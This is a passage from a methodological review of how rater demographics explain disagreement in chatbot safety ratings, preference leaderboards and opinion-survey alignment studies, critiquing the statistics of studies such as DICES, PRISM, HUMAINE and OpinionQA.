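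Homan and colleagues took the steeper rise as a hint that raters of colour are more sensitive to harmful content. However, different people rated the two phases, and everyone on the phase 3 panel lived in the United States, so the change may just reflect who was on each panel. When the researchers replaced phase with an expert's rating of how harmful each conversation was, the extra sensitivity of South Asian raters was small and uncertain.

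The 0.28 probably also has too small a denominator, one that omits the rater and conversation variances. This kind of model fixes the residual variance at 1, and the published table implies variances of about 0.81 for raters and 0.75 for conversations in the additive model. If the denominator included all three, a marginal R² of 0.281 would require the fixed effects to have a variance of 1.0, and conditional R² would be 0.72, well above the reported 0.604. Omitting the rater and conversation variances fits the reported numbers better. The fixed effects would then have a variance of 0.39, about 13% of the total. Phase seems to supply roughly a quarter of that, which leaves perhaps 10% for demographics. This estimate is an inference from the published tables, and much of the 10% comes from the South Asian raters, so it may partly be a difference between countries.

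Adding the fixed effects raises conditional R² only from 0.588 to 0.604. A large rise was unlikely because the null model's intercepts already capture each rater's strictness, whatever its cause, and the fixed effects mostly account for variance already assigned to raters and conversations. The variance left between raters is more informative, since it should fall if demographics explain their differences. It is about 0.71 in the null model, 0.81 in the additive model and 0.65 in the intersectional one, so there is no sign that the separate demographic effects explain much of it.

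Even that check is imperfect, because the null model seems to have used more data. In the table, the additive model's predictive fit (ELPD) is about 9,000 units better than the null model's. But demographics should barely help a model predict a left-out rating when it has already been fitted to hundreds of ratings from the same person. The likely explanation is missing data. Forty-four raters have no recorded ethnicity, and the additive and intersectional models have no coefficient for them, so the software presumably dropped their roughly 15,000 ratings. ELPD is a sum over ratings, and each rating contributes about −0.56 in the null model, so dropping 15,000 would improve the total by about 8,400, or nine-tenths of the gap. This too is an inference, since Homan and colleagues don't report how many ratings each model used. By a similar calculation, dropped ratings would explain only about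 a third of the gap in their models with harm ratings, so those models must differ in some other way as well.

Comparisons between models that need the same information about raters are safer. Going from the additive to the intersectional model improved ELPD by 25, which is tiny for more than 80,000 ratings. In the models with harm ratings, adding intersectional terms improved ELPD by 6, whereas letting each rater have a personal sensitivity to harm improved it by 39. So individuals seem to differ in how strongly they react to harmful content, and their recorded group mostly doesn't predict these differences.

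Simpler analyses also find that demographics are weakly related to ratings in DICES. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) used demographics to predict ratings in several datasets and found a weak signal in DICES but strong ones in Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data and in POPQUORN. Wang and colleagues' low figure for DICES is consistent with this.

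### Which groups agree among themselves: GRASP

Even if demographics explain little overall, some groups may share a point of view. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) developed a method for finding such groups and applied it to DICES-350.

The method starts with in-group cohesion, which is how well the members of a group agree with one another. Prabhakaran and colleagues measure it with Krippendorff's α, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then calculate cross-group cohesion, a similar measure for pairs made up of one member and one outsider. Dividing the first by the second gives the group association index:

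GAI = in-group cohesion / cross-group cohesion

A value near 1 means that group members agree with one another about as much as they agree with outsiders. A value above 1 means that they agree more with one another, and a value below 1 means that they agree more with outsiders.

To find out how large the index would be by chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times. They recalculate the index after every shuffle and see how often it is as extreme as the real one. Each rater keeps all of their own ratings, so the test avoids the problem that the missing rater effect caused in POPQUORN.

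Finally, they correct for the number of groups tested. With 20 groups and a 5% threshold, we would expect one to pass by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets a stricter threshold to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the results that pass.

The table shows the DICES-350 groups that were significant at 5% before correction, and all eight world regions in D3 (the international dataset also called D3CODE).

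| Group | Raters | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | GAI | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DICES-350** | | | | | |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 | Yes |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 | No |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 | No |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 | No |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 | No |
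| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 | No |
| **D3** | | | | | |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 530 | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.361 | Yes |
| North America | 551 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.307 | Yes |
| Western Europe | 552 | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.222 | Yes |
| Arab countries | 516 | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.174 | No |
| Latin America | 549 | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.152 | No |
| Oceania | 517 | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.145 | No |
| Indian cultural sphere | 554 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.043 | No |
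| Sinosphere | 540 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.002 | No |

White men, of whom there are nine, are the only DICES-350 group whose index remains significant after the correction. No age group or gender by itself comes close to significance. The white men's index of 1.262 looks more impressive than it is because it is a ratio of two small numbers. They agree with one another at 0.218 and with everybody else at 0.173, so they still disagree a great deal among themselves.

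Leniency seems to be the main thing they have in common. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the group's cohesion to its strong preference for "safe" over "unsafe", by nearly three to one. Age may also play a part. According to their breakdown, 18 of the 25 White raters belonged to one age band and only two were millennials, so comparing ethnic groups in DICES-350 partly means comparing generations.

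In the table, Asian women agreed less with one another than with outsiders, as did White women. This pattern can easily arise by chance in groups of nine or sixteen people, and neither result is statistically significant after the correction. Still, the table gives no evidence that Asian women share a view of chatbot safety that a company could capture by recruiting a few more of them.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also rank characteristics by the highest index among their groups, and conclude that race combined with gender matters most in DICES-350. This ranking favours combinations, because gender alone divides raters into two large groups, while race and gender together divide them into ten small ones. The highest of ten noisy values will usually exceed the highest of two stable ones.

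### Regions of the world in D3

D3 contains 4,554 social-media comments, which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. About 24 people rated each comment, including at least three from each of eight regions. After correction, the index is significant for three regions and for raters aged 18 to 30, although it is only 1.068 for that age group. The paper's text also reports a significant index of 2.172 for the raters who chose "Other" as their gender, of whom there were only 41, but its table shows that this index isn't significant after correction.

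More groups pass the test for region in D3 than for ethnicity in DICES-350, probably because D3's groups are larger rather than because region matters more. With over 500 raters per region, the test can detect differences that it would usually miss in a group of 20. Agreement among raters in Sub-Saharan Africa is 0.038 higher than their agreement with outsiders, slightly less than the gap of 0.045 for White men in DICES-350.

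Some regional averages also hide differences by age. The Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) has an index of almost exactly 1, but the index is 2.225 for its raters over 50 and 0.405 for those aged 30 to 50. Both results remain significant after the correction. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that individual moral values may explain some of the disagreement.

Neither dataset can separate the effects of culture from those of ethnicity, because DICES-350 balances its raters by ethnicity within one country and D3 balances them across regions. Saakyan and colleagues reviewed safety datasets and found none that stratified raters by cultural background as well as by ethnicity, age and gender.

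### Generated images: DIVE

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, applied a similar design to images. Their dataset, DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), has 1,000 pairs of a written prompt and the image a model generated from it. The 637 raters are spread fairly evenly over 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The groups are better balanced than in DICES-350, but the design isn't fully crossed, because each rater judged only about 50 pairs. Each pair has about 32 ratings.

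Raters scored how harmful they found each image on a five-point scale, and how harmful they thought others would find it. The researchers deliberately favoured images that had split earlier raters, so the overall agreement of 0.24 is probably lower than it would be for a random sample.

To compare two groups, Rastogi and colleagues estimated the chance that a rater from one would give a higher harm score than a rater from the other. A chance of 0.5 means no difference. The share of variance in the last column is a rough conversion that assumes two groups of equal size with normally distributed scores.

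| Comparison | Chance of a higher "harm to self" score | Approximate share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters over White raters | 0.57 | 1.5% |
| Women over men | 0.55 | 0.8% |
| Generation Z over Generation X | 0.503 | 0.003% |

Rastogi and colleagues report significant effects of all three characteristics (p < 0.01), though the age difference is far too small to matter. Their tests adjust for the image's topic and the rater's other demographics, but if they treat one person's 50 ratings as independent, the p-values are too low. The differences were even smaller when raters judged the harm to others (0.53 for ethnicity and 0.52 for gender). People may partly agree about what offends the public even when they differ in what offends them personally.

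Black raters have a group association index of 1.12, which is significant after correction. The index is higher for Black raters who are millennials (1.30) or from Generation Z (1.39), but for those from Generation X it is only 1.06 and not significant. Each of these combinations of race and age has around 40 raters, so the finding is more reliable than the one based on nine White men in DICES-350. No other group passes the correction, and no combination of age and gender is significant even without it. The paper's general claim that narrower groups are more cohesive therefore depends mostly on young Black raters.

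Rastogi and colleagues also simulated the small panels that companies usually use. They repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. They then counted the images for which, in at least half of the draws, the group's average was unsafe and the other average was safe. Of the 450 images related to bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28, or about 6%, that the other panel passed. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed.

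These counts show how a small share of variance could still change decisions about particular images, but they are probably too high. Each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so 100 draws of five ratings mostly reuse the same few people, and repeating the draw can't remove the effect of who happened to be sampled. A better estimate would need a second, independent sample from each group to rate the same images.

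## Ratings of live chatbot conversations: PRISM and HUMAINE

Researchers chose every conversation and image that the DICES and DIVE raters judged. In PRISM and HUMAINE, people talk to chatbots about subjects of their own choosing and judge the answers they get. This setup is much closer to how people use chatbots, but hardly any two raters judge the same item. If two groups give different ratings, the difference may come from the raters or from the conversations they started.

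### How PRISM works

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in November and December 2023. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online research. Two samples of 300 people, one for the UK and one for the US, match the national population on age, gender and ethnicity. The other 900 or so people came from 33 single-country studies. The whole sample still leans White, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country dataset, also criticises this weakness.

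Each participant filled in a survey about their demographics, what they want from an AI and what they value in life. Kirk and colleagues then asked for six conversations: two on any subject, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the top-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated answers, and researchers can link every rating to the rater's survey.

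Because participants rate several answers to the same message, researchers can study which answer each person prefers. Someone who scores everything 20 points lower than their neighbour can still have the same favourite, so rankings based on these choices aren't affected by the differences in strictness that may explain many group differences in DICES. But almost every answer has only one rater, so researchers can't separate rater-by-item differences from differences in quality between answers, or from noise. PRISM therefore can't provide a demographic share of disagreement like those for DICES.

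### Who talks about what

In the first of three case studies, Kirk and colleagues tested whether different people start different conversations. They sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and left the rest unassigned. For each topic, they ran a regression that used the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth to predict whether a message belonged to that topic, controlling for conversation type. Of the coefficients for these traits, 11% were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people talked more about elections and travel. People from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans.

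The 11% is a proportion of coefficients, not of variance. People from different backgrounds also asked many of the same things. Kirk and colleagues found that 84% of small clusters of similar messages were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. One cluster, on whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

But even modest differences in topic can distort a comparison of preferences. Suppose everyone agrees about which answers are better, and model A beats model B on 60% of questions about politics and 40% of questions about cooking. If one group asks about politics 70% of the time, another does so 30% of the time, and both ask about cooking the rest of the time, A wins 54% of its contests in the first group and 46% in the second. This gap looks like a difference in taste but comes entirely from the choice of topics. Topic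 differences can also hide a real difference in taste if they shift the win rates in the opposite direction.

Kirk and colleagues reduce the effect of topic differences on their rankings by using only participants who held equal numbers of the three types of conversation. This can't remove the effect, because an American asked for a controversial subject is still more likely than other participants to pick abortion. A company that wants to know which model serves Nigerian users best should include the topics that Nigerians raise, but those topics are a confounder in a study of whether Nigerians and Americans judge the same answer differently.

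Language creates a similar difficulty. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models. When models were ranked separately for each language family, the ranks of the five leading models differed from their overall ranks by 5 to 14 places on average. Speakers of different languages may want different things from a chatbot, but a model may also write better English than Arabic.

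### Model rankings that change with the sample

The second case study ranks PRISM's 21 models by how often each one beats the others. The order depends on who is in the sample. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 is four places lower among participants in the US and llama-7b is seven places lower in Asia, while mistral-7b is seven places higher in Africa. The order also depends on the subject. For instance, zephyr-7b does well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 does the opposite.

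Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the rankings were so noisy that the top ten models were hard to tell apart. The African and Asian groups were probably not much larger than these samples, because 900 people were spread across every country except the UK and the US. Kirk and colleagues also highlight each model's largest rise and fall across the groups, and the largest of several noisy shifts is usually an overestimate.

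*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for turning people's choices into written principles and applies it to two PRISM groups, one that favoured Mistral-7b and one that rejected Llama-2-7b. These are presumably the same African and Asian participants. The data are thin, with only 30 usable comparisons from the first group and 80 from the second. The first group seemed to prefer concise answers, while the second often wanted more detail, so part of the regional difference may concern length rather than values.

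Kirk and colleagues also report an R² of 0.06 from a regression of scores on features of the answers, such as their length, their formatting and whether the model refused to engage. The regression contains no demographic variables, so this figure does not estimate how much demographics explain.

PRISM may also understate how much groups differ, because the models' answers were so similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested whether standard training methods could learn preferences based on cultural values, such as traditional or secular ones, from PRISM's messages and answers. The methods did poorly because of this similarity. If all four models give similarly cautious replies about abortion, a religious and a secular participant may well choose the same one.

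### Who gets to choose the model

In the third case study, Kirk and colleagues simulated a developer that lets a panel pick one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from the UK and US samples, found the model that each panel rated highest, and calculated how well that model would suit various populations. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others contained 100 people who were all men, all White or all aged 45 and over.

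Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average. In the US, all-male panels tended to make worse choices for the population than mixed panels of the same size. All-White panels of 100 seemed to make slightly better choices than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse ones for non-White participants.

The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of being represented, because it appears to measure people's welfare with the same ratings that the panels used to choose the model. A representative panel of 100, drawn from a sample of 300, contains about a third of the non-White participants. Quirks and mistakes in their ratings affect which model is chosen, and then make that model look better for non-White participants. This can't happen with an all-White panel, which includes none of them. A better test would draw the panel from one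 half of the sample and measure welfare in the other half.

When US participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, they rated it highest only 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everybody. That may be true, but the 45% also reflects differences between messages. A model can answer one message well and the next poorly, which would keep its share well below 100% even if everyone had identical tastes.

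### HUMAINE and the effect of age

HUMAINE gives many more people a simpler task. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 participants in the UK and the US to compare 28 models. All three work at Prolific, which runs the project and supplied the participants. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and compared the models on four narrower qualities, such as communication style and trustworthiness.

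The recruitment covered 22 groups: three age bands in each country, eight ethnic categories and eight political affiliations. Petrova and colleagues estimate a model's appeal to each group with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula. For a given rater, the advantage of model i over model j is

η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (Δu_i − Δu_j) / √3

where θ is a model's general appeal and Δu is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The chance that i wins is then

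P(i wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

where a larger ν makes ties more common. The adjustments simply add up, so the formula can't represent a preference peculiar to, say, young Republicans.

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. For example, Mistral's magistral-medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the same age groups in the UK, it ranked second and tenth. Older people also declared more ties (12.5%) than the youngest group (9.7%).

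Petrova and colleagues don't give a margin of error for the average shifts, and it is probably substantial. They report 119,890 judgments on five questions, which is about 24,000 comparisons, or little more than one per participant. Each model took part in about 1,700 comparisons, and in fewer than 300 per age group if the groups were equal in size. The standard error of a win rate based on 300 comparisons is about 3 percentage points, which can move a model several places in the middle of the table, where scores are close. The statistical model reduces this noise by shrinking the group adjustments towards zero, but doesn't remove it.

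Still, chance probably doesn't fully explain the age effect. The ethnic and political groups are on average smaller than the age groups, so noise should affect them at least as much, yet models' ranks shifted only about half as far across them. Topic is a more plausible explanation, because participants chose what to discuss and the formula doesn't adjust for it. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, a model's rank could change with age without any difference in taste.

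### What the 1% measures

Prolific's June 2026 update, *The State of HUMAINE*, covers 23,707 people, 51 models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner. According to its summary, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of how people judge. This figure is not the share of disagreement about which answer is better that demographics explain.

The claim rests mainly on two results. The first concerns judging style, meaning how a rater's verdicts on narrower qualities fit with their overall vote. Some raters find the winner better at nearly everything, while others prefer the loser on some quality. Demographics are almost unrelated to these styles, with a Cramér's V of about 0.05, or 0.25% when squared. The second concerns engagement, which Prolific measures by how much people write in the optional comments. Demographic group predicts about 1% of that. Neither result is about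 which answer a person prefers, since two raters can have the same judging style and write equally long comments while voting for opposite models.

Later in the update, Prolific says the 1% means that you can't tell how someone will vote from their age or country. This may well be true, but it is a stronger claim than the measurement supports. The closest evidence is that adding information about raters hardly improved Prolific's predictions of the winner, which stayed about 66% accurate. The update doesn't say what that information included, so it is hard to know how thoroughly Prolific tested demographics.

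The share of disagreement that demographics explain would be harder to define for votes like these than for toxicity scores. Age can affect a vote only in combination with some feature of the answers, for instance if older people prefer shorter ones. A researcher would have to choose which features to include, and a poor choice would make demographics look less important than they are.

Prolific also has a commercial interest in how people read these results. Its sales page, *For gaps that automation can't fix*, advertises more than 300,000 participants, over 300 filters for selecting them, and people the company has picked for their discernment. Prolific sells demographic samples, so it has no obvious reason to play demographics down. But the update proposes psychological profiles as a better explanation of how people judge, and Prolific could sell those too.

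### Small tilts and large shifts in rank

The same update reports that models still rank differently in the two countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific argues this is compatible with the 1%, because a slight preference in each person's votes can change a group's ranking once thousands of votes are added up.

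The reasoning is sound, and it would hold even if the 1% did refer to votes. Suppose every model on a leaderboard beats the one just below it 51% of the time. One model in the middle appeals slightly more to younger people, winning 53% of their votes against an otherwise equal opponent and 47% of older people's votes. It will rank about three places higher among the young than it does overall, and about three places lower among the old. If the two groups are equal in size, age explains 0.03² / 0.25 = 0.36% of the variance in those votes.

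Scores on real leaderboards can be even closer together. Moondra and colleagues note that in May 2026 the first and fiftieth models on Arena were only 50 points apart on the Elo scale, a common way to express Bradley–Terry scores. Neighbours were about one point apart on average, so a model could climb three places by winning an extra 0.4% of its contests. Readers can therefore learn little from a shift of a few places about how strongly two groups disagree, unless the study also reports the gap in win rates.

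### Americans and Germans judging the same answers

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to 1,761 prompts on gender-related subjects. The answers came from a chatbot with no safety filter. Each participant rated five prompt-answer pairs drawn at random from the same pool, so people from different groups judged the same kind of material, which avoids the problem of groups rating different topics. They scored each answer for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, for 27,375 ratings in all. The regressions include a random effect for each participant, so they avoid the problem that made POPQUORN's group differences look more certain than they were.

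Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants. The regression tables in the paper's extended version (2025) show that these percentages are changes in odds, not differences in scores. The last column of the table below converts them into more concrete terms.

| Comparison | Judgment | Odds ratio | Agreement if 50% of the second group agree |
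|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black and White raters | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black and White raters | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

Only these seven of the 70 coefficients are significant, and three or four would probably pass the 5% threshold by chance. At least three remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests: the gender difference in bias, the Black–White difference in sensitivity and the age difference in helpfulness. Living in Germany instead of the US made no detectable difference to any of the five judgments.

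The gaps are large enough to matter to a developer, but they explain little of the variation in ratings. By a rough calculation, being Black accounts for at most 0.7% of the variance in sensitivity ratings, and being aged 51 to 60 accounts for about the same share in helpfulness ratings. People within a group also disagree a lot. For toxicity, Krippendorff's α is 0.38 among both women and men, and it ranges from 0.33 to 0.44 in the ethnic and political groups that Ali and colleagues compared.

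### Training a model on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then tested whether such differences carry over into a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned seven small language models separately on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from both groups in each pair. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1.

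Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while using only the majority verdict on each answer reduced it by 0.158. That gap of 0.084 is more than twice the toxicity difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings, so how a developer handles disagreement may matter more than which of these groups supplies the ratings.

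It is less clear that the groups themselves caused the differences. The 138 Black participants gave about 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and models trained on two random sets of 690 ratings might also behave a little differently. Repeating the training on seven models doesn't rule this out if all seven learn from the same two sets. Ali and colleagues would need to compare models trained on random subsets to find out how large a difference chance produces.

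The scores also don't show which model each group would prefer. Black participants were more likely than White participants to call the original answers emotionally aware, yet models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower for emotional awareness. Perhaps a model changes less when its raters already approve of most answers. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of emotional awareness may also be closer to those of White participants. The study validated the automatic scores with two human experts but didn't ask members of the groups to judge the finished models.

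### Why record demographics at all

Demographics don't seem to help a developer much in pleasing one particular person. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned about two years later and talked to several versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. Versions that received only a description of the participant's demographics averaged a rating of 52 out of 100. Those that also received a summary of the person's past preferences averaged 59, about the same as a generic version that had no information about the participant. The descriptions lowered ratings partly because the versions that received them wrote shorter answers, and people tended to prefer longer ones.

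Learning from each person's own earlier ratings worked better, averaging 65, but training on everyone's ratings together came within 1.5 points of that. The gain may be small partly because PRISM has little data on each person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports a median of only 15 test comparisons per person in PRISM and warns that the sample size may explain a failure to find individual differences there.

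Demographics are much more useful for checking whether a system treats some groups badly. A chatbot might insult 5% of users in a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, and 2% of everyone else. Minority membership would then explain only about 0.4% of the variance in who gets insulted, even though members face two and a half times the risk. The same gap in risk would explain even less variance if the minority were smaller, so a low R² does not rule out harm to small groups.

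Detecting such a gap requires knowing which group each rater belongs to. Arena's public data don't identify voters, so Moondra and colleagues could compare languages but not ages or ethnicities. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that few public preference datasets have demographic records as detailed as PRISM's, which makes it hard to study whether raters represent the population or to require that they do. The paper uses PRISM's records to test training on panels that mirror the population. HUMAINE uses its own records to weight its overall leaderboard to match the census. This weighting can't correct for other ways in which Prolific's participants differ from the population. PRISM and the US–German study also recruited through Prolific, so all three samples may be unrepresentative in the same ways.

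People seem to care how developers use such information. The returning PRISM participants rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74 on average when it was based on preferences they had stated or shown by rating answers, and at 53 when it inferred preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits. A developer could respect this preference by keeping demographic records for audits and leaving them out of the chatbot's instructions.

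An audit also needs enough people from each group. Reliably detecting the difference between 5% and 2% would take about 600 people from the minority and 600 from the rest of the population. A sample of 300 that matched the population would include only 30 members of the minority, one or two of whom would have been insulted. Auditors therefore have to recruit small groups well beyond their share of the population, as HUMAINE does, and then weight the results so that any overall figure reflects the population's actual proportions.

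## Opinion surveys and language models matched to population groups

In a national opinion survey, thousands of people answer the same question, so even fairly small groups have enough members for a reliable average. Since 2023, researchers have given language models questions from such surveys and measured how close the models' answers are to those of each population group. A model that matches a group closely can still predict poorly what any particular member thinks.

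### Measuring the distance from a model to a group

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It includes answers from 60 US groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. For each question, they compared the probability a model assigned to each answer option with the percentage of each group that chose it.

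Most of the questions have ordered options, and "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the 1-Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least movement along the scale that turns one set of percentages into the other. For a question with N options,

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

They averaged this over the questions. An alignment of 1 means that the two sets of percentages are identical. Here is an invented example with four options:

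| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Alignment with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | |
| Group A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.77 |
| Group B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.90 |

To turn group A's answers into the model's, we have to move 20% of them two steps, from "a great deal" to "not too much", and another 10% three steps, to "not at all". This gives W = 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.7 and an alignment of 1 − 0.7/3 ≈ 0.77, so the model is closer to group B.

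These scores don't measure how much of the disagreement group membership explains. If we number the options from 1 to 4 and the groups are equal in size, group membership explains 20% of the variance in this example, and the other 80% is within the groups. Two groups with similar scores can also disagree with each other, because a model can be equally far from both in opposite directions.

A model can match a group's distribution of answers perfectly without explaining any of the disagreement within the group. If a model's percentages are identical to group A's and it draws its answers at random from them, its answer will match a randomly chosen member's only 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A model that always answers "a great deal" will match 40% of the members, although its alignment with the group is only 0.67. Predicting individuals' answers requires information that distinguishes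 one member of the group from another.

### What the early models matched

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old. All 60 demographic groups in the study matched the opinions of the US population better than any of the models did. Most models differed from the population about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback tended to be closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people, while models without such training were closer to moderates and people on low incomes.

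Alignment varied more between models than between groups. For example, the alignment of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, ranged from 0.66 with very conservative people to 0.72 with liberals. Across the nine models, alignment with very conservative people ranged from 0.66 to 0.81. Text-davinci-003 scored low partly because it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. No group is that unanimous, so the model's distribution of answers was far from every group's, even when its top answer matched the group's most common one.

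Santurkar and colleagues also told the models which group to imitate, for instance by asking them to pretend to be a Democrat. This brought most models' answers somewhat closer to the group's, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the percentages for each option and ignores the order of the options. An Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't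 make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak that language.

Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond shifted its answers towards that country's, but sometimes much too far. One question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of both Russians and Americans called it unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian. It gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42% of Russians chose it. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that a national average also hides a great deal of variation within the country.

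### Newer models and the direction of group differences

Newer models don't reliably solve these problems. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested six models on eight survey questions, using invented people with specified demographics. On average, the models' percentages were 23 to 31 points away from the population's, and GPT-6-sol was no closer than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. The models got the direction right in only 29 to 51 of 110 comparisons between demographic groups, such as whether men or women were more likely to choose an answer. Giving the invented people the same mix of age, sex, education and region as the survey's respondents hardly changed GPT-6-sol's results.

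*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports much better results. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of group differences correctly 82.9% and 80.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. The Claude models saw some examples first, which may partly explain their success. The two studies also used different questions and populations, so it is hard to say how well current models predict which way groups differ.

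The European study also suggests how small the group differences are. On one set of questions, the national percentages apparently differed from the groups' own percentages by only 5.6 points on average, meaning that 5.6% of answers would have to change for the two to match. The study's system reduced this error to 4.5 points. A model can therefore have a small average error without using any information about groups, and accounting for their differences can reduce that error only slightly.

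### People with the same profile

Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, compared the individual OpinionQA answers of people who shared all their recorded demographics. These people agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.4 to 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, two Asian women, both political independents, disagreed about how much video games contribute to gun violence.

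This shows that people with the same profile often disagree, but not how much of the disagreement profiles explain. For that, we would also need to know how often people with different profiles agree, because some of the agreement between people who share a profile presumably comes from questions that nearly everybody answers the same way.

Hwang and colleagues' discussion of ideology lacks a similar comparison. They point out that around 80% of pairs with similar opinions had different ideologies. But their appendix shows that about 84% of all pairs did, so pairs with similar opinions were only slightly less likely than average to differ in ideology. Ideology clearly mattered for questions about politics, where 40% of the pairs with similar opinions shared an ideology, compared with 16% of all pairs.

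Their prediction test is more informative. They asked text-davinci-003 to predict individual answers from different kinds of information about the person:

| Information about the person | Exact answers right |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% |
| Eight relevant past opinions | 52% |
| Demographics, ideology and eight relevant past opinions | 54% |

Past opinions improved accuracy more than demographics and ideology, which added only two percentage points once the model was given the opinions. The benefit depended on the topic. For questions about guns, accuracy rose from 40% with no information about the respondent to 51% with demographics and ideology, and to 63% with past opinions as well. For questions about America in 2050, the corresponding figures were 43%, 41% and 46%.

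### Voting is easier to predict, but not from demographics alone

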